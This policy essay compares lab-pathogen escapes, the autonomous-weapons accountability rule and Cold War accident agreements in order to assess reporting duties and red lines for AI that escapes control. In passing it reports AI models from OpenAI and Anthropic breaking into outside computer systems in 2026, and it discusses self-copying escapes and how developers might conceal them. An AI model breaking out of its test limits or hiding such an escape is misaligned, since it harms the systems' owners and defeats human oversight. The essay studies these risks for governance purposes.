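Meselson got permission to visit Sverdlovsk in June 1992 and returned in August 1993. His team didn't have the hospital records, so it had to work from a government list of 68 dead people whose families were due compensation, the gravestones in a cemetery section set aside for anthrax victims, and notes that local pathologists had kept on 42 autopsies. The team also interviewed relatives and friends of 43 of the dead.

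The researchers then mapped where 66 patients, including some survivors, had probably spent their days in the first week of April. Fifty-seven had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, running from Compound 19 to the southern edge of the city, and three others lived in it. Sheep and cattle had died in six villages farther along the same line, up to 50 km away.

Five of the victims neither lived nor worked in that part of the city but had attended military reserve classes there, starting on Monday 2 April. Airport weather records showed that the wind blew along the strip for most of that day and rarely did so again that month. Meselson and colleagues concluded that the spores had escaped on 2 April, which meant that the last victim fell ill about six weeks after inhaling them. American analysts had assumed that inhaled anthrax acts within days, so they thought the later victims must have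 eaten contaminated meat.

The amount released is much less certain. In a pipe workshop 2.8 km from Compound 19, about 2% of the workers died. Meselson and colleagues first assumed that 8,000 spores would kill half the people who inhaled them and that people vary in susceptibility as much as monkeys do. On those assumptions, a dose of nine spores would kill 2% of the people who inhaled it. A model of how the cloud spread implied a release of about four billion spores, or a few milligrams. Other assumptions gave a figure 150 times larger, or nearly a gram. The US Defense Intelligence Agency had estimated as much as 10 kg.

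### An accident that revealed a banned program

The amount of anthrax released mattered because the Biological Weapons Convention bans developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents only when their type or quantity has no protective or other peaceful justification. A vaccine laboratory could have had the same accident without breaching the treaty, and a leak of a gram would fit defensive research much better than a leak of several kilograms.

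American intelligence agencies drew that inference within a year. They argued that the number of victims pointed to more anthrax than any peaceful purpose required, so there was a "high probability" that the Soviet Union still had an active weapons program at the site. According to the U.S. State Department's *Intelligence Community Assessment of Disease Outbreak in Sverdlovsk*, the department dissented in part. It agreed that weapons stocks were involved but thought the evidence too weak to show that the site was still producing them.

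The agencies were right about the program. Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of the Soviet biological weapons organization, later said that Compound 19 had produced anthrax on an industrial scale. But the size of the leak was weaker evidence of how much the plant produced than either side assumed, since even a large factory can release only a small amount in an accident.

The convention has no inspectors and offered no good way to settle the dispute. Article V commits members to consult one another about problems. The 1980 conference agreed that they could call a meeting of experts, and later conferences developed this procedure further, as The Trench's *Treaties are like roses* (2022) explains. Members can also complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union had a veto there.

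To keep its weapons program secret, the Soviet government also had to deny the accident. If it had admitted the leak and blamed vaccine research, foreign scientists would have asked to see the building, and a visit might have exposed the weapons. Officers at Compound 19 did say in the early 1990s that they had been working on a vaccine, but they still denied any escape. The official denial worked quite well. The government moved anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, and the program outlasted the Soviet Union.

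### Escapes with less to hide

Other laboratories have let pathogens out without a banned program behind them.

| Escape | How the news came out | Known harm |
|---|---|---|
| SARS, Singapore, 2003 | Government published a full investigation 16 days after confirming the case | One infection |
| SARS, Taiwan, 2003 | Officials announced it the day after the patient went to the hospital | One infection |
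| SARS, Beijing, 2004 | Health authorities reported it about a month after the student fell ill | At least nine further or linked cases, one death |
| Foot-and-mouth disease, Pirbright, 2007 | Government reported it one to three weeks after the escape | 1,578 animals culled, losses of about £200 million |
| Brucellosis, Lanzhou, 2019 | First cases found after about three months, full count after more than a year | 10,528 infections |

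Singapore handled its accident best. A researcher studying West Nile virus caught SARS from a contaminated sample. An 11-member panel that included foreign experts found several unsafe practices at the laboratory, according to WHO's *SARS case in Singapore linked to accidental laboratory contamination* (2003). TerraDaily's *Environment chief apologises for latest Singapore SARS case* (2003) reports that the environment minister, whose agency ran the laboratory, apologized the day the panel's findings came out. Honesty was also easier in this case because the accident had harmed only one person, who recovered.

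In Taiwan, the delay came from the patient, and a government cannot report a case that its own scientists have not disclosed. A senior scientist developed a fever on 10 December but stayed home until 16 December, according to CIDRAP's *Taiwanese SARS researcher infected*. His father said he had known early on that it might be SARS, the Sun Journal reported.

The Beijing outbreak began at China's National Institute of Virology and spread from a graduate student to her mother, who died, and to a nurse. By late April, authorities had isolated or quarantined nearly 700 people in the city, according to WHO's *Disease Outbreak News* (2004). China invited WHO to help investigate. But two other students at the institute had caught SARS in February, and Dhawan and colleagues think the institute probably knew about those infections before it disclosed them. Five officials lost their jobs that July,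 after investigators criticized the institute's parent agency for poor safety and for failing to report its researchers' illnesses promptly.

Britain reported foot-and-mouth disease quickly, even though countries that report it usually lose some export markets. The outbreak would have been difficult to hide because cattle on nearby farms were visibly sick. World animal health rules also require governments to report within 24 hours of confirming a case, and a late report can bring trade bans and fines. Investigators traced the virus to a 1967 strain that only the Pirbright site still used. They attributed the escape to a broken drain between a private vaccine company and a public research institute, which blamed each other. People at the site had long known that the pipes were damaged.

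A state-owned vaccine plant in Lanzhou used expired disinfectant, and its exhaust carried live bacteria to a veterinary institute and surrounding neighborhoods. The plant lost its license, but Dhawan and colleagues criticize the slow official response and the lack of clinical data. So a government may say little about an accident even when it has no illegal program to protect.

### What the counts leave out

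Dhawan and colleagues list 70 reported laboratory leaks between 1901 and 2024. Of these, 56 caused infections in the community and 29 caused deaths. They also searched four research databases, news stories and government reports for features shared by seven of the best-documented cases, and found that one was delayed official action. Because they chose famous cases, the study does not show how often governments delay.

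*Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* reports a broader survey of 2000 to 2021, which counted infections of laboratory workers as well as escapes. The survey found 309 incidents, eight of them fatal, involving 51 pathogens. Procedural errors accounted for 69.3% of the incidents.

Under mandatory reporting, American laboratories sent the Centers for Disease Control 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010. Only 11 involved infections, and none led to a death or to further spread, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*. Fewer than 2% therefore involved any infection, compared with 80% of Dhawan's cases that reached the community. Most of the gap comes from how each list was built, because researchers hear about a leak mainly when it makes people ill, while a reporting law also covers harmless incidents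 such as a broken seal. Even so, a successful cover-up would not appear on any list, and *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* warns that no existing list is complete, partly because the underlying studies rely on laboratories to report themselves.

Two much larger outbreaks remain in dispute. In 1977, an H1N1 influenza virus that had disappeared two decades earlier returned in China and the Soviet Union and spread around the world. It was almost the same as strains from around 1950, so it had probably been in a freezer. Dhawan and colleagues treat it as a laboratory accident. But Chinese and Soviet virologists denied this, nobody has identified a laboratory as the source, and a vaccine containing virus that wasn't weakened enough could also explain it. Western scientists avoided the subject for years because they wanted to keep working with their Soviet and Chinese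 colleagues.

WHO's advisory group on the origins of new pathogens most recently found that spread from animals remains the best-supported explanation for how COVID-19 began. The group says it cannot exclude a laboratory accident because it has not received all the information it requested. Withholding records may therefore hurt even a government whose laboratories did nothing wrong, since outsiders cannot clear those laboratories.

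### The duty to report

The International Health Regulations, which bind almost every country, require governments to warn WHO about outbreaks that could become international emergencies. A government has 48 hours to assess an event and then 24 hours to notify WHO if the event qualifies. It must also share what it knows about unusual events whatever their origin, so the duty covers laboratory escapes.

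The regulations' weakness is that they rely on each government to assess its own outbreaks and provide no penalty if it does so wrongly or not at all. WHO can ask a government to confirm a rumor and can sometimes publish what it has learned from other sources, but it cannot send inspectors without the government's permission.

Governments that report outbreaks honestly may also suffer for it. South Africa announced the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, and within days many countries had banned flights from southern Africa. The International Health Regulations are meant to prevent this by limiting the travel and trade restrictions other governments may impose, but governments often ignore those limits in an emergency.

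### Why a government might hide an accident

Here is an example of these pressures, with invented numbers. Suppose disclosing an accident would do a government 10 units of harm through embarrassment and lost trade. If the government hides the accident, there is a 20% chance that the truth will come out and do 40 units of harm. The expected harm from hiding it is 8 units, less than the 10 from disclosing it, so the government hides it.

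| Situation | Cost of disclosing | Expected cost of hiding | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | Hide |
| Fixed penalty of 10 for the accident | 20 | 0.2 × 50 = 10 | Hide |
| Cost of disclosing falls to 5 | 5 | 0.2 × 40 = 8 | Disclose |
| Penalty of 15, but only for hiding | 10 | 0.2 × 55 = 11 | Disclose |
| Accident would reveal a banned program worth 50 | 60 | 0.2 × 90 = 18 | Hide |

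A fixed penalty for the accident strengthens the incentive to hide it, because a government that discloses is certain to incur the penalty, while one that hides incurs it only if someone finds out. The advantage of hiding grows from 2 to 10. The chance of exposure would have to rise from 20% to more than 40% to make disclosure worthwhile.

Penalizing accidents encourages oversight, but it also encourages concealment when an accident happens. Penalizing only concealment avoids this problem but does little to make anyone careful, so states would still need inspections.

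Reducing the losses from disclosure works well in the third row. Other governments could promise not to impose travel bans, for example, or could send help. But this would hardly have influenced the Soviet Union, because in the last row the banned program acts like a very large fixed penalty that applies whenever the truth comes out. Cutting the ordinary loss from disclosure from 10 to 5 would still leave the government facing a loss of 55 if it disclosed and 18 if it concealed. It would disclose only if it thought the chance of exposure was above about 60%, and Soviet officials in 1979 had good reason to think they could keep foreigners out of Sverdlovsk.

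The model leaves out the people an early warning would have protected. A government that cared about them would disclose more often, and a government that expected most of them to be foreigners might disclose less often.

### Reporting an AI escape

OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed their models' break-ins in 2026, though late. Disclosure has so far brought them mainly embarrassment and official inquiries. If a treaty attached a heavy automatic penalty to every escape, the next company, or its government, might decide not to disclose one.

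Sverdlovsk is most relevant to treaties that would ban whole projects. If governments agreed not to develop AI systems that can copy themselves, and one then escaped from a secret laboratory, reporting the escape would mean admitting the breach. The government responsible would have the same reason to lie as the Soviet Union did. It would also have an excuse, because safety researchers deliberately test whether models can copy themselves. Outsiders would again have to guess from the accident whether the work behind it was defensive. Governments could weaken this excuse by agreeing to declare such tests in advance, because an undeclared test would then be suspicious.

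In other respects, AI accidents differ from laboratory escapes, and while some of the differences make accidents easier to investigate, others make them easier to conceal. A computer can record everything a model does, so an investigator with the logs could reconstruct an escape far more precisely than Meselson could reconstruct a cloud of spores. But the developer can delete those logs. In Sverdlovsk, the KGB took the hospital records but left the gravestones and missed the pathologists' notes. If an AI system quietly copied some files, an outsider might find no comparable evidence unless the victim had kept good records of its own.

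A government hiding an AI escape would also need a different kind of cover story. Anthrax, SARS and influenza all occur in nature, so a government can blame a laboratory escape on infected animals. Computer break-ins do not occur naturally, so it would probably blame criminals or another country's hackers. Moscow's story about tainted meat accused only a few careless traders, but a false story about hackers could lead the injured country to retaliate against a government that had nothing to do with the accident.

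The biggest difference between AI escapes and laboratory escapes is that a private company will usually know about an AI escape before its government does. Other countries are then warned only if the company tells its government and the government tells them. If companies report 70% of accidents and governments pass on 70% of those reports, other countries hear about only about half of the accidents. Laboratories have had a milder version of this problem, as when the officers at Compound 19 kept the leak from the Defense Ministry.

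An international duty to report, like the one governments accepted for nuclear accidents after Chernobyl, would therefore depend on national laws that require developers to report to their own governments. Canada has had such a law for laboratories since 2015. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2022* (Abalos, Gauthier and colleagues, 2023) counts 40 confirmed reports of people exposed that year, including two suspected infections. Canadian officials also track how long each laboratory takes to report. For AI developers, the reporting period would need to start when an employee first notices a possible escape. If it started only after the company had finished investigating, the law would have allowed OpenAI's delay in telling Australia.

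## Does the rule that responsibility cannot pass to machines carry over from autonomous weapons?

The rule carries over, but it settles less about who is responsible for an escaped AI system than for a weapon. Under the rule, a government or company cannot blame the machine once an accident has come to light. But someone who launches an autonomous weapon has decided to attack, while the people behind an escaped AI system may have decided only to train it, test it or connect it to a network. The rule does not determine which of them owes the victims anything, and it does not by itself prevent an escape.

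### How the rule developed

The rule comes from talks on lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which find and attack targets without a human operator. Governments hold the talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. According to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026), the treaty has 128 parties. They decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision.

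Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* recounts that the parties endorsed eleven guiding principles in 2019. Under the second, humans must keep responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons because "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and states should consider this across a weapon's entire life cycle. In 2023 a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) also applied the life cycle idea to states' legal duties, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*.

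From 2024 to 2026 the group spent 30 days in formal meetings on a draft known as the rolling text. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the version dated 18 December, makes states, parties to a conflict and individuals responsible at all times for "their decisions with regard to LAWS". The 2019 wording mentioned only decisions on use. The newer wording also covers a ministry's decision to buy a weapon without testing it, even if no soldier ever fires it.

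The same draft says that humanitarian law, the law on how parties fight wars, imposes obligations on states, parties to a conflict and individuals, "not on machines". The Beijing statement on AI red lines instead addressed its rules to AI systems, including the rule against improving themselves without human approval. The rolling text sets a similar limit but gives the duty to states, asking them to ensure that a weapon cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning".

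The report that the experts adopted on 4 September 2026 appears to still contain the rule. The day before, Peru praised the draft for recognizing that accountability cannot pass to machines, according to a transcript in United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The following week, the group's chair listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the agreed elements, as United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* records.

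The December draft included a paragraph directing states not to manufacture, acquire, stockpile or transfer autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully. The chair's draft of 3 September omitted it, and Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines objected or expressed regret. Austria later complained that a few delegations had forced fundamental changes at the last minute. The omitted paragraph would have been the most useful model for AI red lines, because it applied before anyone used the weapon.

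Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) says nearly 130 countries agreed to the report. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey said for the record that the text created no new legal obligations, and that wherever it said states "must" do something, it only restated duties each state already had. This is a natural reading of the rule on responsibility, since the December draft makes people responsible "in accordance with applicable international law" and so adds no duty that existing law lacks.

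The rule also applies only to weapons. The September report describes an autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can find and attack a target, with loss of life, without a human operator intervening. The lawyer Aurel Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that this could include sensors and software that merely might contribute to an attack. On that reading, a general AI model that helps a military choose targets could count as part of a weapon. The OpenAI agent that entered Australian government systems would not, because the incident involved no weapon, death or armed conflict.

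The chair explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. A definition of dangerous AI systems would still need the same approach, because few developers design a system to escape.

### The Review Conference

The convention's members met in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' text. Support for a treaty had been growing. In September 2025, 42 states had called the rolling text a sufficient basis for negotiations, and a year later over 70 did, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the September report did not fully reflect the progress made but was good enough to start from. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98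 states in favor of binding rules (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

A clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen states supported a one-year deadline. According to Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, little of this remained by the end. Russia had already blocked the agenda on the opening Monday. On Friday night the majority gave up the word "protocol" and offered an instrument with "binding and non-binding elements". At about two in the morning, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and the mention of prohibitions and restrictions, and by half past three both were gone from the text.

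The final mandate is to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The experts will continue drafting until 2028 and recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず* (2026).

Russia had said in September that it considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and wanted each state to choose its own methods of human control. The American position is less clear from the published accounts. Løvold blames both countries for weakening the text, but all the specific objections he reports from the last night came from Russia. The United States has for years preferred voluntary measures, such as the declaration on military AI it launched in 2023.

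The wide agreement on responsibility should therefore give campaigners for AI red lines little encouragement. Russia and Turkey could accept that responsibility stays with people because, as they understood the text, it required nothing new of them. The majority could now negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as other governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The same approach would have a serious drawback for AI, because a treaty without the United States would not cover the companies whose models broke into other people's computers in 2026.

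### Whether anyone is fairly responsible

Philosophers debated this rule well before diplomats adopted it. In *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that we normally hold people responsible for a machine because they can know what it will do and control it. A machine that learns by interacting with its surroundings will inevitably make mistakes that its makers cannot predict. Society must either give up such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

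Robert Sparrow applied the argument to weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). Suppose an autonomous weapon kills people who were trying to surrender. The programmer may have warned that it would sometimes attack the wrong targets. The commander deployed it but did not choose the target. Punishing the machine makes no sense, because it cannot suffer. Sparrow thinks fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly be held responsible for each death, so he concludes that it is wrong to use these weapons at all.

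The usual reply is that people answer for the risks they take, even when they cannot predict the particular harm. An officer who orders artillery fire near a village does not know where every shell will land, but he is responsible for giving the order. Sparrow finds it increasingly unfair to hold people responsible in this way as the machine makes more of the decision. His objection is reasonable for a new weapon whose faults nobody knows, but it is much weaker when the officer still uses the weapon after it has gone wrong several times.

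Gaeta (2024), in *Who Acts When Autonomous Weapons Strike?*, asks who legally performs the act when a weapon hits the wrong target. For the war crime of attacking civilians, the act is launching the attack, and the user does that whatever target the software then selects. The user's guilt depends on his state of mind. The Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal seems to have accepted recklessness about whether the victims were civilians as sufficient, while the rules of the International Criminal Court require intent. A careful commander whose weapon malfunctions may therefore be innocent, but Gaeta cautions against assuming this in every case, for example if the weapon had hit unintended targets before.

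The argument is stronger for states. An attack by a country's armed forces is the country's own act, even if the weapon strikes a target nobody chose. Under the law of state responsibility, it matters whether the people involved were performing a state function, and nobody has to prove that their conduct caused the breach. Boutin conceded that the link to human conduct might become too weak if a system operated entirely beyond human intervention. Gaeta sees no reason for this concession. If deciding to deploy a weapon is enough to establish the link when the operator can barely override it, it should also be enough when the operator cannot override it at all.

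Gaeta calls doubts about this "a dangerous intellectual exercise", because governments could use them to blame unlawful attacks on software that nobody can explain. The warning is reasonable, since armies already disclose little about how they choose targets, and such software would give them another reason to withhold that information.

Sparrow and Gaeta can both be right, because Sparrow asks whom it is fair to blame and Gaeta asks who is legally responsible. A state can owe compensation for an accident even if none of its officials deserves punishment, as it can under the rules on falling satellites. Matthias therefore overlooked the possibility that society could keep the machines and decide in advance who will pay compensation.

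### When the wrong person takes the blame

The law might also hold the wrong person responsible. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies how people work with automated systems, described this danger in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that a human operator who had little control over an automated system can similarly absorb the blame for an accident and protect the technology's reputation. Her examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, people stressed the operators' mistakes more than the automation that had left them confused or unprepared.

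One of Gaeta's examples, a 2019 crash near Los Angeles, illustrates the problem. A Tesla running on Autopilot, the company's driver assistance system, sped through a red light and killed two people in another car. A court convicted the driver, who was supposed to be supervising the system. In December 2023 Tesla recalled the software in two million cars, under pressure from a regulator that wanted the company to do more to keep drivers attentive. The conviction may have been correct, but the recall suggests that the driver was not the only one at fault.

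The rule on responsibility could make such outcomes more common. It rules out blaming the machine but does not make the manufacturer responsible, so blame may fall on whoever was closest. The rolling text offers some protection, because under it states "should" give operators understandable controls, clear instructions and proper training. That wording is weaker than the draft's provision on individual accountability, which states "must" ensure.

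Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the experts in March that responsibility is meaningful only if people have meaningful control over the weapon. This is a good principle for individual soldiers and engineers, who should not be punished for what they could not influence, but it would let companies and governments escape responsibility by giving up control.

The person closest to an AI accident might be the engineer who set up the test network. After the break-ins by Anthropic's models, for example, dismissing one engineer would have satisfied the rule that a human must be held responsible. But it would not have affected the people who decided to run tests for months without an independent check of the internet connection, and it would have given the next engineer who made a mistake a reason to keep quiet about it.

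### From a weapon to an escaped system

If an army releases an AI system to attack an enemy's computers, the rule applies almost as it does to a missile, because a commander decided to attack. An accidental escape differs in several ways.

| | Autonomous weapon | Escaped AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Last important human decision | To launch an attack | To train, test or connect the system |
| What people wanted | Damage to a target | A test result or a finished task |
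| Who was in charge | The armed forces | Usually a private company |
| Existing rule against the result | Yes, for example the ban on attacking civilians | Only for some results, and none against copying itself |

Gaeta's argument depends on the last two rows. An attack by the armed forces is clearly an act of the state, and the ban on attacking civilians binds the state directly, whatever weapon it uses. With a private developer, there is no clear act of the state, and even with a government laboratory, there may be no rule that binds the state directly.

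The phrase "decisions with regard to" is broad enough to cover training, testing and connecting an AI system. But the rolling text makes people responsible for their decisions without saying that this includes everything that follows from them. This distinction matters little for a weapon, because a decision to attack is already a decision to do harm. But a decision to run a hacking test is ordinary and usually lawful, so a developer could accept full responsibility for the decision, show that it was reasonable, and still deny owing anything for the break-in that followed.

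A rule for AI would have to cover failures to act as well as decisions, because sometimes nobody made a decision. Neither Anthropic nor its contractor Irregular decided to give the models a route to real companies. It happened because nobody checked. The rolling text partly covers such failures for weapons, since under it states must take all appropriate steps to prevent violations of international law on their territory. But that wording, like the UN norm on cyberspace, would often not cover an accident at a private company.

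The law of the sea requires states to make the master of a ship help people in distress. Gaeta notes that lawyers now debate whether this duty exists for an autonomous ship with no master on board. An AI treaty that placed its duties on "the operator" would have a similar problem, because a system that has copied itself onto a stranger's server has no operator in the usual sense. The treaty would have to name the developer or the government instead.

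An escaped AI system could also operate for longer than most weapons, because it could keep running as long as it had access to computers. Most weapons finish operating soon after launch, and a drone eventually runs out of fuel. The rolling text also calls on states to limit how long an autonomous weapon operates, how large an area it covers and how many attacks it makes, and to use weapons that people can switch off in time or that disable themselves. If an escaped AI system had been running for a year, its developer could plausibly say that other people's failures had contributed to the damage, such as a cloud company ignoring warnings or the victim not installing a security update.

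The number of copies would make the problem worse. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (2016), a report by the military analyst Paul Scharre, warned that a software flaw in one autonomous weapon is likely to exist in every identical weapon, so a whole fleet could fail in the same way at the same time. Copies of an AI model would share their flaws too, and if the model could copy itself, nobody would have decided how many copies to make.

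### What the rule does and does not settle

At least one company has already tried the excuse that this rule blocks. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a passenger relied on wrong information about refunds from the airline's chatbot. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$800. A government whose laboratory had lost control of an AI system might be tempted to make the same argument about much greater damage.

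The rule would also improve some of the proposals for AI. It would remove the exception that Nayak and colleagues would make for a cyber weapon that acts outside its programmed limits. Salib and Goldstein's plan for AI systems that own property would let a company assign its riskiest work to a system with almost no money, and the rule would close that gap by keeping the company responsible alongside the system.

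The rule also helps with interpreting the language developers use about accidents. Anthropic's diagnosis of "recklessness" in its models may be a helpful description of how Claude behaved, and the company did not use it to avoid blame. But a court can punish a reckless employee and cannot punish a reckless model. Under the rule, evidence that a model tends to be reckless is a reason to look harder at the people who knew this and still ran it with internet access.

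Ruling out a machine's responsibility does not by itself make anyone else liable, however. The Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay because, under the ordinary law of negligence, the airline owed its customer a duty of care and had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. There may be no such settled law for a dispute between states over an AI accident.

Suppose an American company's model escapes while a British contractor is testing it, copies itself to a data center in Ireland and damages a hospital's records in Kenya. The developer, the contractor, the data center's owner and three governments could all truthfully say that responsibility had not passed to the machine, and each could say that it belonged to one of the others. The rule does not establish which of them is responsible, what standard of care applies or how much compensation the hospital should receive.

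The rule also doesn't prevent accidents, except by making people slightly more careful if they expect to answer for them. The text in the weapons talks relies mostly on other provisions for that, such as requests for testing, limits on where a weapon can operate, and a means of switching it off. Negotiators working on AI would have to rewrite those provisions most, because they assume that people can confine a weapon to one area, and an AI system on the internet can reach several countries before anyone notices.

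## Are loss-of-control red lines better understood as mutual safety agreements?

Some loss-of-control red lines are better understood as mutual safety agreements. A government that loses control of an AI system will probably be among the first to suffer, so it has reason to prevent this even if no one threatens it. Rivals who share this fear can make a mutual safety agreement, which reduces the risk of accidents and rests more on shared interest than on threats. This description fits rules on containing AI systems and reporting escapes well, but it is less apt for bans on building certain systems, because a government that breaks such a ban may expect to gain a great deal.

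In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that slowing AI down to gain time would "likely be a good thing", but that a meaningful slowdown would require several leading labs in more than one country to take part, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. A country that stops alone gives up the benefits and is still exposed to everyone else's accidents. Governments can use a red line to assure each other that they will all hold back, which is different from using it to threaten punishment for crossing it.

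### A race between two countries

Suppose two countries each decide whether to race to build the most powerful AI or to hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. Each country that races has an independent probability *p* of losing control of its system, and if either does, both countries get −10. If neither loses control, a country that races alone gets 6 and the other gets 0, while if both race, each has an expected payoff of 3.

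A country racing alone therefore expects 6(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 6 − 16*p*, which exceeds the 4 from mutual restraint only if *p* is below 0.125.

If the rival is already racing, a country that joins in avoids disaster only if neither has an accident, which has probability (1 − *p*)². Its expected payoff is then 13(1 − *p*)² − 10. If it holds back, its expected payoff is −10*p*, because it gains nothing from the race but still suffers if the rival has an accident. Joining is better when *p* is below 3/13, or about 0.23.

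| Chance of an accident per racer | Both hold back | One races alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 4 each | Racer 5.2, other −0.5 | 1.7 each |
| 0.2 | 4 each | Racer 2.8, other −2 | −1.7 each |
| 0.3 | 4 each | Racer 1.2, other −3 | −3.6 each |

At 0.05 this is a prisoner's dilemma, like Salib and Goldstein's game between humans and an AI. Both countries race and each gets 1.7, when each would have got 4 if both had held back. A friendly declaration would change nothing. A penalty for racing would have to exceed 1.2 to make a country hold back when its rival does, and about 2.2 to make it hold back even if its rival races.

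When the danger is 0.2, the game is a stag hunt, named after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any of them may leave to chase a hare. A country that expects its rival to hold back should do the same, because 4 is better than 2.8. If it expects the rival to race, it should race too, because −1.7 is slightly better than −2. Each country can therefore keep its promise without being threatened, provided it is confident enough that the other will hold back. The confidence required depends heavily on the danger. At 0.2, holding back is the better choice if the rival has at least a 21% chance of doing so. At 0.15, that chance must be at least 69%, so an agreement would need much better inspections.

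At 0.3, each country should hold back even if the other races. An agreement is hardly necessary, though governments might still want one to share evidence and warn each other.

### When governments disagree about the danger

A problem arises when two governments have different estimates of *p*. Suppose one believes it is 0.05 and the other believes it is 0.2. The first will race regardless. The second would hold back if the first did, but it can see that the first won't, so it races too. If the second government's estimate is right, both can expect to lose 1.7 instead of gaining 4.

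If the second government believed the figure was 0.3, it would hold back alone and expect to lose 3. It might then look for a way to stop its rival, and could find sabotage attractive.

The two governments also need different things from an agreement. A government that sees a stag hunt wants reassurance, such as inspections that show its rival has stopped. One that sees a prisoner's dilemma could sign the same text, welcome inspections of its rival, and keep racing itself unless it faced a large enough penalty. Either raising the skeptical government's estimate from 0.05 to 0.125 or imposing a penalty of 1.2 would remove its temptation to race against a restrained rival.

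Real governments also make such choices repeatedly, which makes cooperation easier. At 0.05, a country that breaks an agreement gains 1.2 once. If its rival responds by racing in every later round, the country loses about 2.3 in each of them. It should keep the agreement if it values each round at least 35% as much as the one before. This assumes that there will be later rounds, and a race for superintelligence might not have any.

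### What rivals agreed in the Cold War

In January 1968 an American B-52 carrying four hydrogen bombs crashed near Thule in Greenland, close to a radar built to warn of a Soviet attack. There was no nuclear explosion, but if there had been one, American commanders might have concluded that the attack had begun.

On 30 September 1971 the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Accidents Measures Agreement. Each promised to keep improving its safeguards against accidental or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons. Each would tell the other immediately about any unexplained incident that might set off a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war, and would try to make the weapon harmless. Each would also report worrying unidentified objects detected by its warning systems, and announce in advance any test in which a missile would leave its territory in the other's direction. The agreement did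 not provide for inspectors or penalties.

Its record is hard to assess, partly because safeguards are secret. It clearly did not make either side candid about false alarms. In November 1979, a training exercise loaded onto an American warning computer looked like a massive Soviet attack. Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev complained to Washington after the story reached the press. When a Soviet satellite wrongly reported American missiles in September 1983, Moscow kept the false alarm secret, and the public learned of it only in the 1990s.

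The Incidents at Sea Agreement, which the leaders of the American and Soviet navies signed in May 1972, did better. Their warships had been following, crowding and sometimes hitting each other for years, and in 1967 an American destroyer collided with Soviet ships on two consecutive days. The agreement required captains to keep well clear of each other and barred them from aiming guns or missiles at passing ships or shining searchlights into a ship's bridge. It also barred pilots from practicing attacks on the other side's ships. Officers from the two navies met each year to review complaints.

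Dangerous encounters became much less common but did not stop. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships that were asserting a right of passage through Soviet waters in the Black Sea. The dispute was about law, so good seamanship could not have settled it. The agreement was effective against incidents that neither government wanted. Around a dozen other countries later made similar agreements with Moscow.

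The two sides also learned from each other about locks for nuclear weapons. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks, known as permissive action links, for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could fire them without a code from higher command. That December, John McNaughton, the Pentagon's chief lawyer, described the idea in a public speech, partly so that Soviet officials would hear it. The United States lost nothing if locks made Soviet officers less able to start a war on their own. The Soviet Union eventually had its own locks, though it is hard to tell how much they owed to the American example.

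These agreements did not slow the arms race, and both countries added thousands of warheads in the 1970s. In the game's terms, they lowered *p* and kept racing, which was sensible even for governments that trusted each other in nothing else. If two racing countries both lowered *p* from 0.2 to 0.05, each country's expected payoff would rise from −1.7 to 1.7. The Cold War agreements are therefore good precedents for a red line that requires governments to contain their AI systems and report escapes, but poor precedents for one that forbids recursive self-improvement, because neither superpower had to give up a weapon it wanted.

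They also had a practical advantage because armed forces owned the ships and bombs, so a defense minister could order his own side to comply. AI negotiators lack that advantage, since most of the systems that escaped their limits in 2026 belonged to private companies.

### The duty to warn after Chernobyl

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl exploded early on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told no other country. On 28 April, radiation alarms went off at a Swedish nuclear plant more than 1,000 km away, and Swedish officials began asking questions. Moscow made a short announcement that evening.

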